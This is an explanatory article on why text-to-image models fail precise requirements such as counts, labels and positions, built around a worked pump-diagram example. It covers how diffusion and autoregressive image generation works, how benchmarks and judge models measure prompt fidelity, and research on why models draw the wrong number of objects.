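# Precision failures of text-to-image models and their effect on professional work

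## How does a text-to-image model turn a prompt into a picture?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The technology reached a wide public after OpenAI showed its model DALL-E in January 2021. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* that its products generate 4 billion images a week. Almost any plausible result will do for a mood picture or a party invitation. A technical diagram is harder because its readers rely on the details, and a generated diagram can look finished even when it breaks several of the prompt's instructions.

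Suppose a technical writer needs a figure for a manual and types this:

> A cutaway diagram of a centrifugal pump on a white background. Show four bolts. The inlet is red and sits on the left. Label exactly five parts, INLET, IMPELLER, SHAFT, SEAL and OUTLET, with a line from each label to its part. No other text.

Apart from the subject, this prompt contains 15 requirements of six kinds. A requirement is a single demand that a person can check by looking at the picture.

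| Kind | In the pump prompt | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Count | four bolts | 1 |
| Attribute (a feature of one thing) | white background, red inlet | 2 |
| Position | inlet on the left | 1 |
| Label (exact wording) | the five names, correctly spelt | 5 |
| Relation (between two things) | a line from each label to the right part | 5 |
| Exclusion | no other text | 1 |

Most of these requirements are either met or not met. A slightly orange red is acceptable for the inlet, but a pump with five bolts is wrong, and so is a label that reads IMPELER.

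### From prompt to pixels

Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, is the standard example of an open diffusion model. Anyone can download its weights (the numbers set during training), so researchers can inspect every stage. Its dimensions are small by current standards, but many later open models keep the same order of operations.

The prompt first goes through the text encoder, a neural network that turns text into numbers. The encoder splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a vector of 768 numbers for each of 77 slots. It discards any text beyond the last slot. Each vector depends on the tokens before it, so the vector for "red" in the pump prompt carries some trace of "inlet". The rest of the system receives the prompt only as these vectors, and nothing marks "four" as a quantity or "no" as a prohibition.

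The picture starts as noise. A random number generator fills a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers per cell, 16,384 in all. An integer called the seed determines which numbers the generator produces. The grid is called the latent, and it is the compressed form in which the model builds the image. The finished picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes 786,432 numbers, 48 times as many, so working on the smaller grid saves a great deal of computation.

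Next comes denoising, and it helps to know how the network acquired the skill. Its developers took hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, compressed each one to a latent $z_0$, and mixed in a known amount of random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the noise level, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (an almost clean latent) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The network takes the noisy latent, the level $t$ and the caption's vectors $c$, and outputs an estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2$.

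To make a new picture, the program starts with a latent grid of random noise. The network estimates the noise in the grid, and the program removes part of it and feeds the slightly cleaner latent back to the network. This typically takes twenty to fifty rounds. The early rounds settle the large shapes, such as where the pump body sits and which side the pipe enters, and the late ones fill in edges and texture.

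The prompt steers each round through attention. Every cell of the latent produces a query vector, and every token of the prompt produces a key vector and a value vector. The network compares a cell's query with all 77 keys, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and feeds the cell the weighted average of the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

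where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. A cell where the inlet is forming ought to put much of its weight on "inlet" and "red". No rule compels it to, and a bolt nearby may pick up some "red" as well. The network also applies attention among the cells themselves, which is how the left half of a housing comes to match the right half.

With attention alone, pictures follow their prompts rather loosely. The usual remedy, classifier-free guidance, is to run the network twice in every round, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and to exaggerate the difference:

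$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

A common setting for $w$ is about 7.5. Higher values make the picture follow the prompt more closely, but they reduce variety and, past a point, make the colours less natural. Guidance also makes it harder to exclude things. The instruction "no other text" puts the word "text" among the tokens that the cells draw on, and guidance then amplifies its influence. Users of open models often avoid this with a negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt with the unwanted thing so that guidance steers the picture away from it. This works for a watermark on a landscape, but in the pump diagram a negative prompt of "text" would also steer the picture away from the five labels the writer wants.

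After the last round, a separate network called a decoder expands the latent into pixels, with each cell becoming roughly one block of 8 by 8 pixels. Very small lettering may be lost in the compression.

### No parts list and no inspection

Throughout this sequence, the diffusion model has only the latent and the prompt vectors, with no entry such as "bolts: 4". A drawing program, by contrast, stores each bolt as an object in a file, so anyone can count them. The diffusion model does hold some information about objects. A map of the attention weights for "inlet", for example, will often show a patch roughly where the inlet appears. But the patch has soft edges, and no later stage compares it with the prompt.

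Training does not supply the missing list either. The training objective averages error over the whole latent and has no term for the number of bolts. A fifth bolt occupies only a few of the latent's 4,096 cells, so it has little effect on the average. Training does make the network better at typical pictures of pumps, but if typical pumps have six or eight bolts, a picture with four becomes harder to get.

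Generation also stops after a fixed number of rounds. If the setting is 30, the decoder runs after the thirtieth round, whatever the latent contains. The basic pipeline has no component that checks the result, but a person can look at it and start again.

The same prompt gives different pictures with different seeds. The prompt narrows the range of likely pictures, and the seed selects one from that range. Repeating a prompt with the same seed, settings and software gives the same or nearly the same picture, while a new seed changes the angle of view, the shape of the casing and the thickness of the lines. This variation is useful where the prompt leaves details open, but it also affects details the prompt specifies. One seed may give four bolts and a misspelt SHAFT, and the next may give five bolts and correct spelling. A single picture, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of whether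 a model can draw the pump reliably.

Companies have built this variation into their products. Google's Gemini app can return up to four images for one prompt, or up to ten for paying subscribers, so that users can compare them (Keverenge, 2026, *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing, transparent backgrounds*).

### Image models built on language models

Many newer systems depart from this design. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (2026) described one of them, HiDream.ai's HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, in *仅次于OpenAI！智象未来图像生成模型评分位列全球第二*. The model puts pixels and words into one shared space of tokens and uses a single network for both understanding and drawing, whereas the usual design chains a text encoder, a compression network and a diffusion model. The company argues that detail and meaning get lost each time information passes from one module to another.

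The image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o takes a related approach. The Prompt Engineering Guide's *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide* describes it as autoregressive and says OpenAI has confirmed this. A language model writes by predicting the next token from all the earlier ones. An autoregressive image model does the same with tokens that stand for pieces of a picture, so the prompt, the conversation and the part of the image already made all belong to one sequence. The language model's grasp of grammar then directly affects the image, which should help with an instruction like "a line from each label to its part". Chance still affects the result because such a model ordinarily picks each token at random from a set of weighted candidates.

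Some systems also plan the image first. ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI launched in spring 2026, can work out the composition and search the web before it produces any pixels, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* describes a three-level "complexity" setting that now lets developers control the amount of planning, separate from the "quality" setting that governs rendering. A written plan can contain the parts list that Stable Diffusion lacks, though the drawing stage may still fail to follow it.

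The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a safety test that gives an idea of how much language ability these image models have. To find out whether Images 2.5 could help with biological or cyber attacks, OpenAI gave it question sets meant for language models and had it write its working and final answer inside a picture. Graders then marked the answer. The models stayed below OpenAI's thresholds for high risk, but the test would make little sense for a system like Stable Diffusion, which cannot work through a question.

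The leading companies disclose little about how their image models work. OpenAI would not tell The Next Web whether Images 2.0 uses diffusion, autoregression or a mixture. The system card for Images 2.5 describes the sources of training data in general terms and the safety filters in some detail, but omits the architecture. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) places Google's February 2026 image model in a series of "natively multimodal reasoning models", a label that fits several ways of generating pixels.

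Explanations of why models miscount or misplace objects rest mostly on experiments with open models. Applying them to closed models is an inference, and a fair one when a closed model makes the same kind of mistake under the same conditions. But two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons, and a cause that researchers have traced in Stable Diffusion's attention weights may have no counterpart in a model that generates images token by token.

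### The leading models in December 2026

OpenAI's GPT-Image models and Google's Nano Banana line are the leading text-to-image models. The main public evidence comes from voting sites such as Arena, where people choose between two anonymous pictures made from the same prompt and the site turns the votes into a rating. Images 2.0 entered Arena's image board at 1,512 points, 242 ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2, a record lead according to The Next Web. Under the standard rating formula, that gap means voters prefer Images 2.0 about 80% of the time. In September 2026 OpenAI held the top three places on the boards that The Rundown AI followed, although the two newest entries were still preliminary.

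Both companies have since released successors, OpenAI's Images 2.6 on November 4 and Google's Nano Banana 3 on December 8, too recently for a settled rating. Chinese models are some way behind on Arena. *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report on the site's weekly rankings, placed the best of them, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5, 11th at the end of November with 1,296 points. The report cautions that the votes reflect users' taste and are not an absolute test of ability. An attractive picture of a pump can therefore win even if it shows the wrong number of bolts.

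The makers' statements are mostly about editing. OpenAI released Images 2.5 on September 8, 2026, with two versions for developers: Flare for speed and Sunburst for precision. In the launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), OpenAI said that the model is better at changing only what the user asks it to change, keeps earlier edits more consistent over a long conversation, and cuts waiting time by up to half compared with Images 2.0. It also made two claims that bear on the pump: the model handles more complex layouts, and it is more likely to retain individual details as instructions become more specific. OpenAI gave no accuracy figures for any of these claims. In the system card, it also claims better "infographic accuracy and layout", but all the percentages there concern unsafe images.

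The Next Web repeated a claim that the previous version, Images 2.0, renders text with roughly 99% accuracy, but did not report whether that counts letters, words or whole pictures. If it counts letters, a figure with five labels is much more likely to contain an error than if it counts whole pictures.

Images 2.6 brought faster generation, animated GIFs and, in OpenAI's description, greater precision when users refine a picture. Google also emphasises precision. In *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*, Alessio and Segaran (2026) introduce the model as "our most precise image model". According to Keverenge, this precision includes letting users select one object and edit it without disturbing the rest, split a flat picture into layers, set a colour by its exact code and apply a particular font. These features make a wrong picture easier to repair, but they are weaker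 evidence about how often the first picture is right.

The companies are more cautious on that point in their technical pages than in their launch posts. OpenAI warns developers that its models can still have trouble placing text precisely and may have difficulty positioning elements exactly in "structured or layout-sensitive compositions", which would include labelled diagrams. Google DeepMind says that its Pro image model can get spelling and fine details wrong and may misinterpret data in infographics and annotated diagrams, and it tells users to verify the results. Its *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* page lists poor rendering of small text as a known limitation of February's smaller Flash model.

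For a task like the technical writer's, OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* recommends naming every required component, stating what the picture must leave out, and then verifying the labels and factual relationships in the result. The guide also gives a sample prompt for a business slide with market figures, and warns users to check each number and "any extra percentage the model adds".

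## How is the match between a prompt and a picture measured?

A person can check the pump diagram against its 15 requirements in a minute or two. Checking ten models on a thousand prompts, with four pictures per prompt, would take the same person about half a year. Researchers have therefore automated most of the work, and a model's score depends heavily on the method they choose.

Two imaginary pictures help to compare the methods. Picture A shows the pump in handsome shaded steel, with every word spelt correctly, but the SHAFT and SEAL labels are swapped. Picture B is a flat grey drawing that meets all 15 requirements.

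### Item accuracy and the all-correct rate

Picture A meets 13 of its 15 requirements, or 87%. That sounds respectable, but the figure is unusable in a manual. There are two ways to add up such results over many pictures. Item accuracy is the share of single requirements that the pictures meet, and the all-correct rate is the share of pictures that meet every one of their requirements. With $x_{ij}=1$ if picture $i$ meets requirement $j$ and 0 if it does not, $n_i$ requirements for picture $i$, and $M$ pictures:

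$$\text{item accuracy}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j x_{ij}}{\sum_i n_i},\qquad \text{all-correct rate}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i}x_{ij}$$

Item accuracy alone does not determine the all-correct rate. If a model draws the pump ten times and gets 10 of the 150 total requirements wrong, its item accuracy is 93%. The all-correct rate is 0% if each picture contains one error, but 90% if a single picture contains all ten.

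The all-correct rate is the more useful measure for someone who needs a finished figure, because one wrong label is enough to spoil it. Item accuracy helps estimate how much repair a typical draft needs and shows which kinds of requirement fail most often.

The share of details a model gets right can be much higher than the share of pictures it gets entirely right. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) has 800 prompts, each with three to ten "atoms", meaning objects, attributes (including counts) or relations. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. People checked each atom in pictures from eight models. Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba, did best. It got 85.3% of atoms right, but only 35.8% of its pictures had every atom right.

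Multiplying the chances of getting each atom right explains most of this. If every atom had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of pictures would be entirely correct across prompts of these lengths. The same calculation gives 20% for prompts with ten atoms, yet the four strongest models averaged close to zero on the most complex prompts, probably because long prompts contain more counts and relations, which the models got wrong far more often than objects. Newer models have come out since, so these figures are out of date, but the calculation applies to any model.

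### Overall similarity: CLIPScore

The first of the five methods compares the picture as a whole with the text and gives it one number. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. One network turns the picture into a vector $v$ of 512 numbers, the other does the same for the text, $c$, and the score depends on the angle between the two:

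$$\text{CLIPScore}=2.5\times\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

The factor of 2.5 stretches the cosines, which usually fall between 0 and about 0.4, over a range from 0 to 1.

Hessel and colleagues designed the score for grading captions of existing photographs, and it is good at detecting a wrong subject. In their test, it rated a true caption above a copy with one noun swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", 87% of the time. Researchers later used it to grade generated pictures against prompts, where exact details matter more. The version in the paper shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so lettering 24 pixels high in a 1,024-pixel diagram becomes about five pixels high. CLIP is also poor at counting. Pictures A and B contain the same parts and the same words, so their scores would probably differ very little, and the shading could easily affect the result more than the labels.

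### Object detectors with rules: GenEval

A detector-based test checks a picture against each part of the prompt. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses 553 short prompts in six groups: one object, two objects, a count from two to four, a colour, a relative position, and two objects with different colours. The detector Mask2Former finds the objects in the picture and draws a box and an outline round each. A program then follows fixed rules to count the boxes and compare the positions of their centres, and it passes a cut-out of each object to CLIP to identify its colour. A picture passes only if everything in the prompt is right, so a GenEval score is the share of pictures that fully match very short prompts.

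GenEval can identify the specific error in a picture, such as three cups where the prompt asked for four, which CLIPScore cannot. In a human study of 1,200 images, GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On counting, GenEval's agreement with people was 22 points higher than CLIPScore's.

GenEval's weaknesses come from its object detector, which recognizes only the 80 classes of everyday objects in a photo collection called COCO. Pumps, impellers and bolts are not among them, so GenEval cannot score the pump diagram. Even with objects in those classes, Ghosh and colleagues reported trouble with overlapping items, objects with holes, and clip art.

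The larger problem appeared as image models improved. For GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues collected over 23,000 human annotations on the old GenEval prompts and compared them with the automatic scores (both in percent, with the prompts used as written):

| Model | GenEval's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
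| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval was accurate for the models of its time but became less accurate for newer ones, a problem that Kamath and colleagues call benchmark drift. The drift also affected how models ranked. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image ranked below Bagel and Qwen-Image on GenEval, but people ranked it first. Many papers report gains of two or three points on GenEval, which are much smaller than an error of 17.7 points.

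People also found the old prompts too easy to separate the best models. After a language model had expanded the prompts, the four strongest all scored 94.8% or more. An audit in *EPIC* (2026) is consistent with this. GPT-5.5 checked 227 pictures that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. Even so, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026) still reports GenEval scores with the official detector.

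### Questions for a judge model: TIFA and later checklists

Judge models, which answer questions about images, have largely replaced detectors. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-3 to pick out the elements of a prompt and write two questions about each. For "a photo of three dogs", the element "three" leads to "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?" A second language model filters out bad questions, and the judge model answers the rest from the picture. The score, a form of item accuracy, is the share of answers that match the prompt. TIFA scores had a correlation of 0.60 with human judgements, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore.

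Questions can cover materials, activities or a pump's labels, which a fixed list of object classes cannot. But the list of questions may be incomplete. If GPT-3 generates "is there a label SHAFT?" but no question about where the label's line ends, picture A gets full marks. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon et al., 2024) also found that TIFA and similar methods did not significantly beat CLIPScore, a similarity score, on a hard set of naturally occurring errors.

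*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) describes a later method, VQAScore, which replaces the list of questions with a single one: whether the image shows the entire prompt. The score is the probability that the judge model gives to "Yes". GenEval 2 returns to separate questions, with a method named Soft-TIFA. GenEval 2's prompts come from templates, so a program can write exactly one question per atom. Soft-TIFA averages the probabilities that the judge model gives to the correct answers. The ordinary average estimates item accuracy, and the geometric mean, which falls faster when one value is low, is meant to track the all-correct rate.

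The geometric mean separates good pictures from bad ones fairly well. Given one correct and one faulty picture at random, it gives the correct one the higher score about 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. However, it overestimates the all-correct rate. Human checkers found 31.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures fully correct, but the geometric mean was 44.6%. The mean can stay high even when a picture probably fails one requirement. In the pump example, if the judge model gives 14 requirements a probability of 0.99 and one a probability of 0.05, the picture is almost certainly wrong, but the geometric mean of the 15 values is 0.81.

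Recent checklists use stronger judge models, which still make mistakes. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), a Gemini model disagreed with the human consensus on 168 of 1,200 checks, or 14%, while individual people disagreed with that consensus about 5% of the time. Just over half of Gemini's disagreements involved combinations or relations, which include misdirected label lines. *DynEval* (2026) shows that another trained evaluator, EvalMuse, makes mistakes with counting and with negation, which would matter for "no other text".

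The choice of judge can also affect a ranking. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), a test of pictures made from several reference images, replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4 as judge and kept everything else the same. The top three models remained the top three, but three models below them changed places.

### Reading the lettering: OCR

For text inside a picture, the usual method is optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns lettering into a string of characters. A program then counts the edit distance, the number of single letters that someone would have to add, remove or change to get the requested text. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TextPecker*, give the standard score as

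$$S = 1-\frac{N_e}{N_t}$$

where $N_e$ is the edit distance and $N_t$ the length of the requested text. IMPELER for IMPELLER is one error in eight letters, which scores 87.5%. The five pump labels have 28 letters in total, so the same slip gives 96.4% for the whole figure. By words, the figure scores 80%, and it still fails as a figure. If the 99% accuracy claimed for Images 2.0 refers to letters, and errors fall independently, only about 75% of pump diagrams would have all five labels spelt correctly.

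An OCR score covers spelling and nothing else. Picture A gets 100%, because both swapped labels are spelt perfectly.

OCR can also overrate how well letters are formed. It is trained to recover the intended word from poor print, so it tends to read a deformed letter as the right one or skip it. Zhu and colleagues tested how well various models detect malformed characters in generated images, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. On English text, three OCR systems scored 0 and GPT-5 scored 0.17. The team's own checker, trained on marked examples of damaged letters, scored 0.87.

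Specialised checkers, by contrast, may work less well outside their makers' own tests. On Chinese text, TextPecker scored 0.93 in its makers' test. *TextVerifier* (2026) introduced a different test, in which TextPecker scored only 0.59 and the paper's own checker scored 0.84. The two tests define the task differently, which may explain part of the drop.

Comparing two OCR systems does not solve the problem. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) found that PaddleOCR and DeepSeek-OCR gave consistent error rates, which rules out an oddity of one program but not an error that both could share, such as reading damaged letters as intact.

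### Preference votes

The fifth method asks people which of two pictures they prefer. Suppose 100 people see pictures A and B. Seventy glance at them and choose A because they like its shaded steel, and thirty follow the label lines and choose B, the drawing. If one model won 70% of its comparisons with another, the standard rating formula would put it about 147 points ahead, even though picture A would mislead a mechanic and picture B would not.

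Most votes on public sites are also about pictures other than technical diagrams. Arena analysed more than 4 million prompts from its users and classed about 43% as photorealistic or cinematic. It now ranks models separately in seven categories, including text rendering but not technical diagrams. A model's rank can vary by category. In January 2026, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 was 13th overall and 6th for portraits.

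Several experiments have tried to measure looks and correctness separately. In *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026), 15 people compared pictures made with two prompt-editing systems, StruPO and VisualPrompter, on both looks and consistency with the prompt. On a set of COCO prompts, StruPO won on looks for 71% of prompts and lost for 15%, but it won on consistency for 31% and lost for 36%. A single question about preference would probably have hidden that StruPO did slightly worse on consistency.

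Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, showed 47 people sets of four faces and told them the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. People ranked the faces they found attractive higher, even when the instructions mentioned only fidelity and quality. In a simulated leaderboard built from these rankings, attractive generated faces finished about 124 points ahead of less attractive real ones. That figure can't be applied to diagrams, but the study shows that careful wording reduces the influence of looks without removing it.

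People can judge accuracy well if the task is specific. The checkers for GenEval 2 had a box to tick for every atom. The raters in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) had instructions to check counts, colours and positions, and not to prefer a picture for being more typical or attractive. Both tasks are much closer to a technical editor's work than an Arena vote is.

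### How far can judge models be trusted?

Most current tests rely on judge models, so the judge's error rate limits what the tests can show. The most detailed evidence on counting comes from Li, Wang and colleagues' *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (November 2026). They generated 6,240 pictures of seven kinds of thing, and people counted the items in each one.

One experiment used 1,140 pictures from Qwen-Image-2512 in which people had found the objects clear enough to count. The judge model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered a series of yes/no questions about each picture, such as whether it contained exactly four drawer fronts, then exactly five, then six. The counts ranged from one below the smallest that people had recorded for that kind of object to one above the largest. For each picture, "yes" was the correct answer to only one question.

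Of 5,819 usable answers, 97.11% were correct. But for only 90.44% of the pictures did the model accept the human count and no other.

Both figures come from the same answers. There were 168 wrong answers, and they fell on 109 pictures:

- For 59 pictures the model accepted a single wrong count. That takes two errors, a "no" to the right number and a "yes" to a wrong one, so these pictures account for 118 wrong answers.
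- For 30 pictures it accepted no count at all, which is one error each.
- For 20 pictures it accepted more than one count. The remaining 20 errors mean that each had one "yes" too many.

The first figure is 168 errors out of 5,819 answers, and the second is 109 spoiled pictures out of 1,140. The first also looks good partly because "no" is usually the correct answer. A model that always answered "no" would have got about 80% of the questions right without identifying the correct count in any picture.

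The errors were very unevenly spread:

| What the judge model counted | Pictures | Only the human count accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs | 180 | 100% |
| Traffic lights | 180 | 100% |
| Turbine blades | 120 | 99.17% |
| Power-strip sockets | 180 | 98.33% |
| Cell phones | 180 | 97.78% |
| Clover leaflets | 120 | 70.83% |
| Dresser fronts | 180 | 63.33% |

Dressers and clover account for 101 of the 109 spoiled pictures. The judge model counted sockets and turbine blades almost perfectly, and those are parts too, so the errors don't show that judge models can count only whole objects. The table doesn't show how well the model would count bolts on a pump, so a test that depends on bolts needs its own human check.

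A normal checklist asks only about the requested number, so the relevant error is answering "no" when the count is correct. This happened for 89 of the 1,140 pictures, or 7.8%. Such errors accumulate in an all-correct rate, which counts a picture only if it passes every question. A judge model that was wrong on 2.9% of questions, independently, would approve a flawless pump diagram on all 15 requirements only about 64% of the time. A low all-correct rate may therefore partly reflect the judge's mistakes.

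Judge models' errors can also distort comparisons between image models. On the main set of 2,280 pictures, people scored Qwen-Image-2512 25 points above another open model, FLUX.2-dev. Li and colleagues tried five judge models with four sets of instructions each. All 20 combinations reduced the lead, by between 7.5 and 25 points. One combination almost erased it, even though its average score over both image models was within three points of the human average. People also scored a third model, Z-Image, above FLUX.2-dev, but the judge model reversed that order with all four sets of instructions tested. The reversal depends largely on the traffic lights, which FLUX.2-dev often drew in forms that people rejected as uncountable but the judge model accepted.

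More capable models still often miscount. On clover pictures that people had marked as countable, GPT-5.5 matched the human count 59.92% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 56.96%. Both models date from the first half of 2026, and the audit did not include newer ones. The layout of the instructions also had an effect in a test on 228 pictures, where placing the example images before the text, away from their labels, roughly halved one judge model's chance-corrected agreement with people.

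Judge models do better on some other requirements. On 390 pictures used to test simple positions such as "left of", the three Qwen3.5 models agreed with the human label about 95% to 96% of the time.

The human labels also have limits. The annotators were all members of the research team. In a sample of 280 pictures, two annotators agreed on 98.39% of counts when both considered the picture countable. For traffic lights, they agreed on only 86.39% of pass or fail verdicts, mainly because they differed over which malformed pictures to reject.

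## Why do models draw the wrong number of things?

Image models draw small groups of objects correctly far more often than large ones. In *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Kajić, Wiles and colleagues used a benchmark called GeckoNum to ask 12 models for exact numbers of objects, up to ten, and had five people count the objects in each picture. DALL-E 3 was the most accurate, drawing the right number in 45% of its pictures. On the simplest prompts, its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points from one object to two, by 9 more from two to three, and by 23 more from three to four. All 12 models tended to draw too many objects. Prompts for zero objects were also hard, and DALL-E 3 consistently failed to draw a cake with no candles. Google later reported in *Imagen 3* (2024) that its new model scored 12 percentage points higher than DALL-E 3 on GeckoNum's exact-number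 task.

Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*, tested 15 models on requests for up to 15 objects. In their benchmark, T2ICountBench, each model made four pictures per prompt and passed if any one was right. Even by this lenient standard, the best model, Imagen 3, passed on only 43% of prompts. Pass rates were roughly 60% to 80% for one to five objects, 10% to 30% for six to ten, and below 10% for 11 to 15 in almost every model. If the four tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, a 10% pass rate means a single picture is right about 2.6% of the time. Rewriting the prompt to split a large number into smaller groups generally didn't help.

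Newer models are much better at small numbers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, had people count the objects in 3,088 pictures, most of them from five open models, without telling them what the prompt had asked for. Alibaba's Qwen-Image did best:

| Objects requested | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with exactly that number | 100% | 94% | 94% | 50% | 63% | 25% | 13% | 6% | 0% |

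Each column is based on only 16 pictures, so the dip at eight may be chance. When asked for 12 to 30 things, Qwen-Image drew the right number in 21% of pictures, and the other four models did so in between 0% and 13%.

Researchers have proposed several causes: the text encoder may represent number words weakly, training captions may rarely mention high numbers, models may default to a typical number of objects per scene, and objects may merge when they compete for the same part of the picture. More than one of these can be true, and the main cause may be different for four objects than for forty.

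### Number words and training captions

Many image models have used CLIP as a text encoder. CLIP is a network trained on captioned images, and it is also the basis of CLIPScore. In *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues (2023) argued that CLIP had little chance to learn numbers. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, for captions with a spelled-out number that matched the number of objects a detector found in the picture. They found more than 158,000 examples for "two" but only about 100 for "ten". For more than six objects, people usually write "many" or "a group of". CLIP's training also gives numbers little weight, because the nouns are usually enough to match a caption to its picture.

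To correct this, Paiss and colleagues trained CLIP further on pictures with two captions that differed only in the number. A picture of three dogs, for example, had a true caption and one that mentioned six. An image model using the retrained encoder followed requested numbers more reliably, so weak encoding of number was at least part of the problem for models of that time.

Text encoding is probably not the main problem now. Yue and Vance checked whether it preserves large numbers in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a 2024 model that is poor at drawing the requested number of objects above ten. They fitted a simple statistical model to the CLIP vectors of some number words and used it to place a number word it had not been fitted on. It ordered large numbers correctly in 89% of pairs, and small ones in 98%. So the vectors distinguish "twelve" from "twenty-five", but the image generator doesn't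 turn the difference into more objects. Amplifying the number word didn't fix this.

In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) removed the text encoder, so counting errors could not come from misreading a prompt. They trained small diffusion models from scratch on computer-rendered scenes of one to ten spheres, and supplied the count as a code with one slot per number. Counting accuracy still depended heavily on the number of training pictures. With 2,000 pictures the models were nearly perfect, because they had memorized them. Accuracy dropped sharply at 10,000 and 50,000 pictures and recovered at 100,000. Models trained on colours or relative positions, in scenes with two objects, stayed above 90% throughout.

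Jeong and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3 draws a number better when that number appears more often with objects in LAION-2B captions, which suggests that a shortage of captions is the cause. But when they made low counts more common in their own training sets, the skew mattered much less than the size of the set and the complexity of the scenes did. Their skew was mild, however, with 22,550 pictures of the most common count for every 3,000 of the rarest. In the captions that Paiss and colleagues collected, the ratio was more than a thousand to one, although their filter probably exaggerates it because detectors miss objects in crowds.

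More balanced data doesn't solve the problem on its own. In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) further trained three existing models, with 2.5 billion to 12 billion parameters, on up to 500,000 synthetic pictures in which every count from 1 to 50 was equally common. None drew the exact number in more than 23% of pictures, and beyond 5,000 training pictures, extra data tended to make the results worse. The researchers updated only a small set of added weights, so a model trained on such data from the start might do better.

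Training on the usual objective can make counting worse. When Jeong and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 further on pictures with correct counts, the training error kept falling while counting accuracy declined. This can happen because the objective has no term for the count.

### Starting noise and habitual scene sizes

The random noise a picture starts from also affects the count. Zhao and colleagues kept the starting noise fixed and varied the requested number between 30 and 50. Each noise grid tended to produce a particular number of objects, and about half of the pictures clustered around that number regardless of the number requested.

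Yue and Vance ran a similar test on models without the extra training, and their results complicate this. When they changed "twelve" to "twenty-five" in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and kept the noise, the composition stayed much the same but the number of objects changed, rising for desks and falling for coils. Across many kinds of object, when the two counts differed, the larger request produced more objects only about half the time, as expected by chance. Replacing only the fine detail of the noise, with the requested number unchanged, moved the count about two-thirds as far as changing the number did. Past ten, then, changing the number word in this model affects the count much as a random change to the noise does.

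The results were different for small numbers. For requests between two and eight, the larger number produced more objects in 80% to 99% of such pairs, depending on the model. With Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 [klein], a small open model, the number of objects also loosely followed the number requested up to about 25.

When a request exceeds the number of objects a model can draw reliably, the model tends to draw roughly the same number however many are requested. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew a median of between 4.5 and 8.5 objects for every request from 12 to 30. For requests of 12, 16, 20, 25 and 30 objects, Qwen-Image's medians were 12, 12, 15.5, 16 and 15.

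Training can create such a habit. Yue and Vance continued training a copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on crowded pictures the model had generated, but shuffled the numbers in the captions so that they carried no information. The copy then typically drew 33 to 36 objects for each requested number from 12 to 25. So the model can draw large crowds but lacks a link between a large number and a crowd of that size. Habit could also explain errors at small numbers, such as extra bolts on the pump, although this experiment didn't test that.

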